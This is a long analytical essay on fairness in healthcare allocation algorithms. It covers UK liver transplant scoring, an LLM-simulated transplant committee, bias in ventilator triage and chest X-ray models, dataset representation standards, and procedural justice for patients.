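In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and people lived longer after joining the list. Survival after the operation did not worsen, although critics of sickest-first rules often expect it to.

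The longer-term results are less impressive. In the comparison period before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so at least one year was worse than any in the comparison period. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

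These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes. The pandemic temporarily closed several centres to adult transplants. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, which by itself would have sent more livers to areas where people had been waiting in worse health. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list and a better measure of need explain any lives the scheme has saved. If they are right, a national list with a simpler score might have worked as well, but Allen and colleagues' simulation is evidence that the choice of ranking also mattered.

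### When cancer raised predicted survival

A separate fault affected people with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to the *Lancet*, reported results that made no medical sense. If two patients were alike except that one had cancer, the scheme predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and during the first three years the scored list rarely gave livers to people with cancer.

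The scheme used separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to its own group. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each formula described its own patients reasonably well, so nobody could have found the problem by reading one alone. It appeared when somebody ran the same patient's details through both and compared the results.

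Raj Prasad and colleagues defended the scheme in the *Lancet*. According to a reader's comment beneath the article by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Prasad and colleagues also pointed to the fall in deaths on the waiting list. Another letter warned that MELD, the American severity score that the critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients.

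The scheme's defenders have a good reason for ranking many cancer patients below people whose livers are failing. But that reason does not explain the result Attia and colleagues found, because a tumour should not lengthen the life of an otherwise identical patient. A lower overall death rate does not show that the scheme treated cancer patients properly either. NHS Blood and Transplant changed the formulas in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion among its advisers, it also set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the formulas for patients without cancer, even though that factor had been statistically significant. People can evidently correct an allocation score, though the correction for cancer took more than four years.

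### What the official review decided

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2024 and 2025. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and families to complete a survey in March. In April seven patient organisations sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which 103 people also signed. The signatories wanted the service to count more than five years, reconsider the weight on age and give some weight to quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing."

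The organisers presented draft recommendations to patients on 23 September 2025, at two online meetings that PSC Support's *NLOS* advertised. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in younger adults. Its reply six days later, PSC Support's *NLOS* response to the review, describes the main proposals in the draft:

- Base the score on need, including clinical facts that the old severity score leaves out and, if possible, quality of life.
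- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Put cancer and the less common conditions into one system, with standard extra points for diagnoses that the score would otherwise undervalue.
- Let patients appeal against their priority, and publish a tool for calculating scores.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter on cancer. A month earlier, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have (*Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, 2025). As of early December 2026, the agency does not seem to have announced a date for the new score. Patients have some reason to worry about delay, since the draft review acknowledged that changes agreed more than five years earlier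 had still not happened.

The present score already ranks people largely by how soon they will die, so moving from benefit to need would mainly change how the service treats age. If age had not affected the score, the older and younger patients in the Edinburgh records would have had similar scores, because they were equally ill by the usual measures. But if older people do die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, more of them would die waiting once age was ignored. The review would then be accepting more deaths on the list in order to treat equally ill people alike.

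Including quality of life would help younger patients in a different way. Suppose each year of waiting is worth only 0.4 of a healthy year. Over five years, Ida's gain rises from 2 to 5 − (3 × 0.4) = 3.8, and Jon's from 4 to 5 − (1 × 0.4) = 4.6. The gap between them narrows from 2 to 0.8 because the transplant spares Ida more years of waiting. Quality ratings can count against disabled people, as discussed in relation to QALYs, but here a low rating for life on the waiting list raises a patient's priority. A patient with a disability that a transplant cannot cure would still lose out if the service also applied the ratings to life after the operation.

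The same agency recently decided to prioritise younger heart patients. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that from the second week of December 2026, children who urgently need a heart will have priority over adults for suitable hearts from adult donors. Urgently ill children had been waiting about five times as long as urgently ill adults, and the agency expects the change to increase heart transplants for children by a third. The change can be defended as a way to even out waiting times as well as to favour the young. Children already have priority for livers, so the liver score most disadvantages young adults, who lose that priority and fall to the bottom of the ranking when they move to the adult list.

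### An AI committee for the waiting list

A patient gets a score only after a hospital has put them on the transplant list. In many countries a committee of specialists decides who is listed, and committees differ in how they treat similar patients. Researchers at the University Health Network (UHN) in Toronto simulated such a committee with large language models, giving each one a role such as surgeon, liver specialist, cardiologist or social worker. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes the study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in April 2026.

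The researchers used records of about 8,400 transplant candidates from 2004 to 2023. They examined outcomes for people who received a liver and added simulated patients, some with conditions that automatically rule out a transplant. The AI committee turned down 98% of those who should not have had one. It predicted whether a transplant would bring a survival benefit with 92% accuracy at six months and 95% at one year. Most of its mistakes involved patients with cancer or complicated histories.

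These figures are less impressive than they look. Patients with conditions that automatically rule out a transplant are the easiest cases for a committee to decide. Most recipients also survive the first year. If about 85% are still alive after five years, as Narayanan and colleagues say of British patients, a program that predicted survival for every recipient would be right about one-year survival at least 85% of the time, and probably more often.

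The records show how long recipients lived with a new liver, but not how long they would have lived without one, so survival after the operation is an incomplete test of benefit. They also contain little evidence about people whom real committees wrongly turned away, since those people never had a transplant. If past committees were too strict with patients who had little money or no family nearby, an AI committee could agree with them and still look accurate. UHN's account gives no results by race, sex or income. The team is now testing the system in several countries, and separate results for each group would be more useful than another overall percentage.

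Consistency has moral value. If two similar patients get different answers because they live near different hospitals, neither need nor benefit explains the difference. An AI committee could reveal such cases. A hospital might ask its human committee to reconsider whenever the AI committee disagrees with it, which would help catch arbitrary refusals without giving the AI the power to refuse patients.

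### Scoring patients for intensive care

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American states planned for hospitals running out of ventilators. Their plans, called crisis standards of care, generally gave priority to patients with the best chance of survival. To estimate that chance, many relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems. A high total lowers a patient's priority because it suggests that they will probably die even with treatment.

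The liver list ranks patients by their risk of dying without a transplant, so a higher risk moves a patient up. A hospital rationing ventilators assumes that everyone who needs one will die without it, so it considers the risk of dying with treatment, and a higher risk lowers a patient's priority. If a model overestimates a patient's risk of dying, the same error could therefore help them get a liver but hurt their chance of getting a ventilator.

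Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, reviewed three studies that found this error for Black patients. The studies covered SOFA and three other severity scores, none of which used race. In each study, Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same predicted risk. One possible reason is that SOFA judges kidney function partly by creatinine, the blood measure that caused the dispute over the kidney equation.

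Suppose a hospital has enough ventilators for everyone with a predicted risk of death below 35%. A Black patient whose real risk is 32% but whose predicted risk is 40% does not get one, while a white patient whose real and predicted risks are both 34% does. Utilitarians, whose theory underlies the rule, have as much reason to object as egalitarians, because the hospital has passed over the patient with the better chance of survival. Correcting the predictions would save more lives and treat Black patients more fairly, so the two goals do not conflict here as they did over equal rates of cancer screening.

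A fourth study in the review simulated a complete rationing rule that combined SOFA with an estimate of longer-term survival. At some thresholds, the rule would have caused significantly more excess deaths among Black patients than among others. All four studies applied the scores afterwards to patients whom hospitals had treated as usual, so they show what the rules would probably have done. Tipton and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in three studies and high in one.

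### Correcting for deprivation, or reserving places

A hospital reluctant to adjust scores by race could instead lower the predicted risk of patients who live in deprived areas. How well this works depends on what share of each racial group lives there. Suppose the score overestimates every Black patient's risk by 8 percentage points and is accurate for white patients. If 60% of Black patients and 20% of white patients live in deprived areas, subtracting 8 points from the scores of patients there reduces the average overestimate for Black patients to 3.2 points but makes white patients' scores 1.6 points too low on average. The difference in average error between the groups falls from 8 points to 4.8.

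The adjustment fixes some of the error, but it misses Black patients in richer areas and gives an advantage to white patients in poor ones. Someone who aims only to save the most lives would prefer to correct the predictions directly. On the priority view, the advantage for poor white patients may be welcome, since they too have often had worse lives and worse health care. The hospital should then say openly that it is giving them priority, because their predicted risks will no longer match their real ones.

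Reserving places sets aside part of the supply without changing patients' scores. Suppose a hospital has 10 ventilators, 3 of them reserved for people from deprived areas, and has ranked 20 patients by their chance of survival. The patients from deprived areas rank 2nd, 6th, 9th, 12th, 14th and 17th. Without a reserve, the ventilators would go to the top ten patients, including three from deprived areas.

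The effect of the reserve depends on which ventilators the hospital hands out first. If it starts with the reserved ones, they go to the 2nd, 6th and 9th patients, and the other seven go to the rest of the top ten, so the same patients get ventilators as without a reserve. If the hospital starts with the seven unreserved ventilators, they go to the first seven patients, two of whom are from deprived areas. The reserved ones then go to the 9th, 12th and 14th patients, which brings the number from deprived areas to five. The 8th and 10th patients no longer get ventilators.

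If each step down the ranking lowers the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, the second method saves 0.16 fewer lives on average. A utilitarian would reject even that loss, but someone who wanted to avoid adding to existing disadvantage might think it small enough to accept. Either way, a politician who promised to reserve 30% of the ventilators would be promising very little without also settling the order.

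### How strict ranking widens gaps

Even an accurate score applied in the same way to everyone can leave groups with very different chances. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that this follows from the structure of a priority rule. They compare two ways of sharing out a limited supply, B, among categories of people. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category is served before anyone in the next, and people in the category where the supply runs out have equal chances. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the supply. A person in category *i*, which has *nᵢ* members and a share *wᵢ* of the total weight, then has a chance of

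min(1, *wᵢB*/*nᵢ*).

Their model is general and uses no health data, but it is easy to apply to intensive care. Suppose 100 patients come from a rich district and 100 from a poor one. A hospital puts them into three bands by their chance of survival. The top band has 36 patients from the rich district and 4 from the poor one, the middle band has 34 and 26, and the bottom band has 30 and 70. Strict ranking gives these results:

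| Beds | Rich district's patients served | Poor district's patients served | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 85 | 65 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 9.0 |

As beds run short, a rich-district patient's chance of getting one goes from being equal to a poor-district patient's to being nine times as high. The absolute difference between their chances, however, shrinks as supply falls from 100 beds to 40, because nearly everyone goes without. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the ratio can grow without limit as supply falls. They think the ratio may better reflect how people experience being passed over.

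Now suppose the hospital gives half the beds to the top band, 30% to the middle and 20% to the bottom. With 40 beds, about 27 go to the rich district and 13 to the poor one, a ratio of 2.1, and the ratio stays the same if the supply halves again. But if a bed saves 80% of people in the top band, 60% in the middle and 40% at the bottom, these weighted shares save about 26 lives, while strict ranking saves 32. Few people would accept six extra deaths among 40 patients just to improve a ratio, though reserving fewer beds for the lower bands would lead to fewer extra deaths.

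Strict ranking can favour people who are worse off when it follows need. Tipton and colleagues report that before the United States began using a score to allocate lungs, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%, although the score did not use race. Other improvements in care may explain some of the overall fall, but they seem less likely to explain why the gap between Black and white patients nearly closed.

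Moon and Guha's result also shows that a gap can grow while the rule stays the same. Hits Radio's *Health officials make plea after 'sharp' decline in organ donation* reported in September 2026 that the number of deceased donors in the UK was 9% lower than a year earlier, with 8,700 people waiting for an organ. With fewer livers, a patient needs a higher score to get one. In the Edinburgh records, roughly three-quarters of the older patients and a quarter of the younger ones would score above a cut-off of about 1,100. If the cut-off were 1,436, a quarter of the older patients would still score above it, but probably very few people under 50 would.

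## Who has to be represented in the data and in the decision?

The Edinburgh researchers could compare younger and older liver patients because their records included many of both and listed everyone's age. Many health datasets leave out some of the people a model will be used on, or lack demographic details about the patients. Filling those gaps would represent every group in the data, but it would not give them a say in how the model is designed and used.

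### How data make a model worse for some people

A program learns by reducing its total number of errors, and a small group adds little to that total. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted sudden kidney injury from the records of 703,782 adults. Only 6.38% of the patients it learned from were women, and it worked less well for them. With that mix, a change to the model that prevented one error per 100 men would lower the total even if it caused ten more errors per 100 women. A dataset can also be balanced in one respect and not in another. *Applications and implementation of generative artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* describes heart-scan software that was trained on UK Biobank, whose participants are mostly white but include similar numbers of men and women, and that measured the hearts of minority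 patients less accurately.

Other patients are in the data, but their records have gaps. In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, the ethicist Marshall Chin explains that poorer patients may go to the university's hospital for one admission and to another Chicago hospital for the next. The university therefore has fuller records for its richer patients. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of patients isolated for an infection. Nurses measure their pulse and breathing less often, so a ward alarm may miss that they are getting worse.

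Measurements can also be wrong. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) mentions pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen and read too high on darker skin. Suppose an alarm sounds below 92% and the clip reads 3 points too high for one patient. If that patient's oxygen falls to 90%, the clip shows 93% and the alarm does not sound. More readings from the same device would not help. A model could learn to correct the error only if the data also contained accurate blood tests and recorded skin colour or something close to it.

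### How many patients does a test need?

Small numbers also make it harder to find out whether a model works. Suppose a test set contains 800 ill patients, 40 of them from a minority, and the model flags 80% of the ill patients in both groups. The usual 95% margin of error for a sensitivity *s*, measured on *n* ill patients, is about

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

If measured sensitivity is 80% in both groups, the 95% margin of error is 12 percentage points for the 40 minority patients (1.96 × √(0.16/40)) and 3 points for the other 760. The minority's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. If it were 70% and everyone else's were 80%, a standard statistical test on these patients would probably fail to detect the difference.

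Dividing people by several traits at once makes this worse. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and five age bands make 40 groups, with an average of 20 ill patients in each.

### The chest X-ray studies

In an influential early study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to read chest X-rays. They used three public collections, from a Boston hospital, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), both separately and combined (707,626 images). The models labelled an image "no finding" if they detected no disease. The researchers counted how often ill patients got this label, because a hospital that used the models to sort its patients would make those patients wait longest.

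In the Boston collection, which had the most information about its patients, the models missed illness more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid. They also missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women. Small numbers do not explain this pattern well. Women made up 48% of the collection, and Black patients made up 19% of those whose race was recorded, a larger share than in the American population. The smallest subgroups also did not consistently have the worst results.

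Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that the models' training labels were biased. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate for every group. Doctors also underdiagnose some of the same groups as the models do, so the models may have learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes.

Part of the gap may arise because illness is less common in some groups. The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. The researchers took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. But a single threshold produces the same pattern in a group with less illness, as it did for Hispanic people in the lung screening example. Among patients the models called healthy, women and young people were less likely to be ill than men and older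 people. A higher rate of missed illness therefore does not prove that the models were less accurate on women's X-rays, although the women whose illness they missed would still have gone without care.

The NIH collection had a different pattern, with missed illness most common among men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its scientists are studying. The test set also had just 37 "no finding" images from people over 80, so the result for that age group may be due to chance.

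### Does fairness survive a move to another hospital?

Developers can often close such gaps at the hospital that supplied the data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston images and found methods that nearly eliminated differences in missed illness with little loss of accuracy. They then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere, including Spain and Vietnam. The most accurate models in Boston were generally the most accurate elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In three of the 16 combinations they studied of a diagnostic task and a trait such as age or race, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. In another five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

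One likely reason is that the models could predict a patient's age, sex and race from the image. If older people in Boston more often have enlarged hearts, a model can use signs of age as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but that shortcut will fail in a hospital where the link is weaker. The models that contained the least information about these traits were often the fairest in new hospitals, so a developer who expects to sell a model widely may do better to choose one of them than the model with the smallest fairness gap where it was developed.

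Thresholds also tend to work poorly when applied at a new hospital. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) reports on a model that caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH. With the same threshold, it caught 0.8% at Stanford, even though it still ranked patients well. By contrast, in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models tested on new datasets usually kept their sensitivity but raised more false alarms. How much worse they became depended more on the pair of datasets than on the model's design.

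A hospital that buys a model therefore has to test it on its own patients, group by group. If only 40 of its ill patients belong to a minority group, the estimate for that group will again have a 12-point margin of error. Combining results from several hospitals would narrow the margin but hide the differences between hospitals that made local testing necessary.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with a newer kind of model, which learns from X-rays and their written reports without separate diagnostic labels. On 666 images from Stanford, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but it had larger gaps between groups in how often it missed illness, even though training without those labels might be expected to reduce bias. The size of those gaps is very uncertain.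 If the images had the same mix of patients as Stanford's whole collection, only about 36 came from Black patients, and not all of them had the disease in question. For one comparison of white men with Black women, the paper reports odds of about 1 in 10^206 of seeing such a difference by chance, which is more confidence than so few patients can justify.

### Who is missing?

Three of the five X-ray collections in the 2025 study did not record race. The other two contained almost no children. Boston's had no patients under 18, and 103 of the 223,458 images in Stanford's were of patients under 18.

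Researchers often don't check whether an algorithm is less accurate for some groups, even when they could. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software for pregnancy scans. Only 11 compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five percentage points, by weight, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. Some of the other 67 would probably have found gaps too. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of attention to equity in 23 studies from emergency departments. One team had tested its system on 29 real patients, too few to compare groups.

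Laws and Cockburn (2025) explain in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that people are missing from health data for different reasons at different levels. Locally, someone who cannot get to a doctor leaves no record. Nationally, categories may be too broad to distinguish the groups within them. Internationally, most of the available data come from a few rich countries. Chen and colleagues add that undocumented migrants may avoid hospitals for fear of deportation. Other people attend, but the data do not identify them because a form offers only "male" or "female" or a researcher merges several small ethnic groups into "other". Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023) noted in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* that the American regulator asked developers for demographic information if they had it, but did not require any particular level of representation.

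### The STANDING Together recommendations

The main attempt at an international standard is STANDING Together, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024. It has 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it.

Under the recommendations, dataset creators should say where the data came from, which groups are present, and which are missing and why. They should report how much information is missing for each group, whether any instrument or diagnosis is less reliable for some patients, and what part patients and the public played. Developers who use a dataset should decide in advance which groups a model might harm. They should then report the model's accuracy for each of these groups, with the margin of error, and look for problems in groups they had not considered. If they have adjusted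 the model to change its performance for different groups, they should say how and why. The recommendations do not endorse any such adjustment, because researchers still disagree about whether the methods are valid.

These recommendations are mainly about disclosure. A developer could follow all of them, report that a model had never been tested on children or worked badly for Black women, and sell it anyway. Disclosure still has some value, because a hospital could then refuse to buy the model or limit its use. But nobody has to follow the recommendations unless a regulator, funder or buyer requires it. Laws and Cockburn report that British and Australian regulators have acknowledged them, but that following them in full could be expensive and few tools exist to help.

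### Is proportional presence the right aim?

A model can be unfair even when each group's share of the data matches its share of the population. Arora and colleagues describe a dataset in which an ethnic group appears in the same proportion as in the census, but its members are more likely to have been misdiagnosed. A model trained on this data would learn from many incorrect diagnoses.

Proportional representation can be the wrong aim for test data. If the earlier example had 400 ill patients from the minority and 400 from everyone else, the minority's margin of error would fall from 12 points to 4, while everyone else's would rise only from 3 to 4. A proportional sample would need 15,200 ill patients, including 760 from the minority, to give the minority the 3-point margin that everyone else already had.

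*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) takes this approach by resampling its test images until the groups are equal in size. Resampling makes comparisons easier but adds no new patients, so counting the same 40 people ten times leaves the real margin of error at 12 points. Equal groups also give a misleading figure for the whole population unless the researchers reweight the results to the real proportions.

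Proportional representation also depends on which population the data should match. Data for a kidney model might be matched to the country's population, the hospital's patients or people with kidney disease, and these groups can differ greatly. STANDING Together asks developers to represent the people a model is intended for, and to include groups at particular risk where possible. That is a better standard than a census quota, but developers must still judge how many patients are enough.

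### The cost of recording who people are

A hospital cannot check whether a model works for gay patients without knowing which patients are gay. In some countries, those patients could be imprisoned or executed if that information got out. Even without names, someone might identify a patient with a rare combination of traits by linking several datasets. Where the risk is serious, STANDING Together recommends publishing only totals for each group.

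Giving developers only the total number of patients in each group protects patients' privacy but prevents the most useful test, which is comparing the model's error rates across groups. If a developer knows that 5% of the people in a dataset are gay, but not which ones, it cannot work out how often the model was wrong about them. A hospital could keep the sensitive details itself and give outsiders only the error rates for each group, although rates for very small groups could still reveal something about individuals.

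Chen and colleagues note that Canada and France do not record race in their national health databases, so those data cannot be used to study racial disparities. There are serious historical reasons for a state not to record race. But an X-ray model can still infer race when the records omit it, and researchers then cannot find out whether the model treats people differently as a result. The case for recording a trait is therefore strongest where a model can detect it anyway and patients face little danger if others learn of it.

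### Who noticed the problem in Chicago?

The University of Chicago's length-of-stay model was meant to send case managers to the patients who could go home soonest, and better data would not have changed that purpose. According to Nordling, in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, the work began at the end of 2017 with three years of records. The analysts first used clinical data, then found that adding postcodes improved the predictions but would steer help away from poor, mostly Black areas. The team did not know why patients from those areas stayed longer.

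The analysts noticed the problem themselves. According to UChicago Medicine's account, they began working with the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee and then pushed for formal checks on later models. This shows the value of giving a say to colleagues whose job is to think about equity. It is weaker evidence for public participation, because the account does not mention any patients taking part. If the analysts had missed the pattern, the committee might never have heard about it.

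Removing postcodes might not have been enough, because the hospital had chosen a target that favours people who are likely to leave early. Patients could have asked why case managers were not being assigned to the people most likely to get stuck in hospital. They might also have known what was keeping their neighbours in hospital.

Chin recommends involving patients when hospitals design such models. In *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues make this a principle for every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished model. Early involvement matters because people who first see a model when it is nearly finished can comment on its errors, but are usually too late to change its purpose. Rajkomar and colleagues add that disadvantaged groups may lack the resources or political influence to detect a bias and force anyone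 to correct it.

### Kidney exchange weights from the public

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) let members of the public set a model's priorities directly. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers used public opinion to choose between them.

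They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should count. Age came up most often (80 people), followed by behaviour that affects health (53) and other aspects of health (44). The count for age was probably inflated, because the instructions had given it as an example. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had no other serious health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These facts combine into eight types of patient, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs.

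The researchers turned the answers into a score for each type, so that

chance of preferring type *i* to type *j* = *pᵢ*/(*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*),

where *p* is a type's score. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. The same person at 70 scored 0.070, so the formula predicts that 1/1.070, or 93%, of people would choose the younger one. A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

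The program first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose, from the sets of swaps that reached this number, the one whose patients had the highest total score. In five-year simulations, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the program used the scores. But when it did, the highest-scoring type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the change affected pairs in which the patient had blood group O or the donor had group AB, which are the hardest to match. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made little difference, so the public's ranking mattered much more than the strength of its preferences.

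Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these weights. They wanted to show that the method works, and they say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors, doctors and others.

### Can participants speak for their group?

Respondents to the second survey were between 19 and 70, with an average age of 37, so hardly any can have been as old as the 70-year-olds they were ranking. The researchers did not set out to recruit people with kidney disease. A larger online sample would have given a more precise estimate of opinion in the same population.

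Recruiting from the affected group helps, but one patient with kidney disease has no authority to agree on behalf of the others, who may disagree among themselves. Those who volunteer also tend to have the time, confidence and health to attend. Patient organisations can be unrepresentative too. In the consultation on British liver allocation, a charity whose members are mostly diagnosed as younger adults had an obvious interest in reducing the weight given to age.

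This objection is stronger against some kinds of participation than others. A patient who explains that people in her area miss appointments because there is no bus gives useful information whether or not she is typical. But someone who votes on whether age should count is exercising power over other people, and needs a better claim to represent them. STANDING Together had both kinds of participation. A patient committee of 12 people drew on their own experience of health inequality to improve the wording and scope. Members of the public also made up about 16% of online voters, but removing a recommendation online required 75% of voters to oppose it, and none was removed. Hundreds of people were consulted, but a meeting of 26, including three from the patient committee, made the final decisions, removing three recommendations and adding one.

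### Can a majority choose an unfair rule?

Even a perfectly representative public can be unfair to the people it outvotes. Freedman and colleagues considered only facts about patients that more people wanted to count than to exclude. A patient's criminal record passed this test by nine votes to four, but the researchers dropped it because they kept only the three most popular categories. They suspected more people would have supported it if asked directly. Heavy drinkers would probably lose every vote on whether to count drinking, however good their objections.

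Experts have this problem too. The committees that rationed dialysis in Seattle also favoured people they approved of, and Freedman and colleagues say that committees often set the weights in real exchanges opaquely. A survey at least makes the preferences visible, but it cannot justify them, since a drinker does not have to accept being put last just because most people would put them there.

A health service can reduce the danger by first excluding factors such as race or criminal record from the vote, then letting the public choose among the remaining options. Someone still has to justify those exclusions on grounds other than the vote. Using public preferences only to break ties also helps, because it does not reduce the number of transplants. But it does little to protect patients with blood group O, for whom ties matter most. The simulations can identify such patients in advance, so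 an exchange could show them the likely effect of the weights and hear their objections before adopting the weights.

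## What reasons is a patient owed, and can an opaque model give them?

A heavy drinker who is outvoted on the weights used in a kidney exchange needs a better reason to accept the result than the size of the majority. Agreeing on principles in advance has not provided one. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) recounts how some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing care, but critics found the results too general to settle real cases. Daniels, who had left the hardest rationing problems unsolved, concluded that people would find it easier to agree on a fair way of deciding than on principles.

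He worked out the procedure with the psychiatrist James Sabin. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, hold that a limit on care is legitimate if the process behind it meets four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the health service publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, who want terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant to meeting health needs on a limited budget.
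- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the service can change its policy in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the service meets the other three conditions.

Daniels allowed a committee to develop its reasons as it met real cases, provided that it made them public. It did not have to write down all its principles before it started. A ranking program allows less of this, because its weights have to be set before it ranks the first patient.

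### The four conditions applied to a scoring tool

Suppose a hospital has 50 places on a rehabilitation course and 80 stroke patients who could benefit from it. A model predicts how much independence each patient would gain from the course. The 50 patients with the highest predictions get places, and Maya, who ranks 61st, does not.

To meet the publicity condition, the hospital would have to tell patients that a model ranks them by predicted gain, which facts it uses, and why the hospital chose gain over need. Publishing the code would not be enough, because it does not contain the reason for that choice.

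Predicted gain is plainly relevant. It is less clear whether the model should consider that Maya lives alone. Patients with family at home may practise more and so gain more, but some fair-minded people would object to counting this against her. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) summarises a similar point about age by the philosopher Alex Friedman. Whether age is relevant depends on whether we think lives, years of life or chances of a full lifespan matter equally, and all of these are reasonable views. Even people who agree on which reasons are relevant may disagree about how much weight to give each. The relevance condition therefore rules out a reason like churchgoing, but it often allows several different rules.

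In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Gabriele Badano (2017) objects that the condition permits sacrificing individuals for the sake of groups on the basis of cost-effectiveness calculations. Badano would allow only principles that nobody could reject if everyone were committed to finding principles that the others could not reject either. This test protects individuals better, but a hospital that applied it strictly might have no rule it could use, because every rule for choosing between Ana, Ben and Cy leaves somebody with a serious complaint.

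An appeal could help Maya if her record is wrong, for example because her sister has moved in with her. But if all 50 places are already filled, winning won't get her a place. The hospital would have to hear appeals before the course began or keep a few places back. It would also need a way for people to challenge the rule itself, perhaps with evidence that patients who live alone gain just as much when a therapist visits them.

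For enforcement, someone outside the stroke team could read a sample of refusals and check that patients received reasons and a hearing. Human decision-makers often fail to provide these too. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* cites two earlier studies of intensive care units that both found shortcomings in publicity and appeals, so a scoring tool could fall short of the four conditions and still be an improvement.

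### Group effects that nobody chose

Now suppose the hospital decides that living alone is irrelevant and removes it from the model. A year later, 35 of the 50 patients with family at home have been given places (70%), but only 15 of the 30 who live alone have (50%). Other facts in the records, such as missed appointments, acted as proxies for living alone.

Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues that Daniels and Sabin's procedure misses rules that have the same effect as a forbidden reason even if nobody used that reason, because its relevance condition examines only the reasons people give. One of his examples is NarxCare, an American program that scores people's risk of misusing prescription drugs. Its warning signs include seeing several doctors, using several pharmacies and travelling a long way for treatment. These sound relevant to drug misuse, but they also describe someone with several illnesses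 who lives far from a specialist. Doctors began consulting the scores when deciding whether to prescribe painkillers. Research by Jennifer Oliva and Angela Kilby found that the criteria disproportionately affected women, people of colour, rural residents and people with poor insurance.

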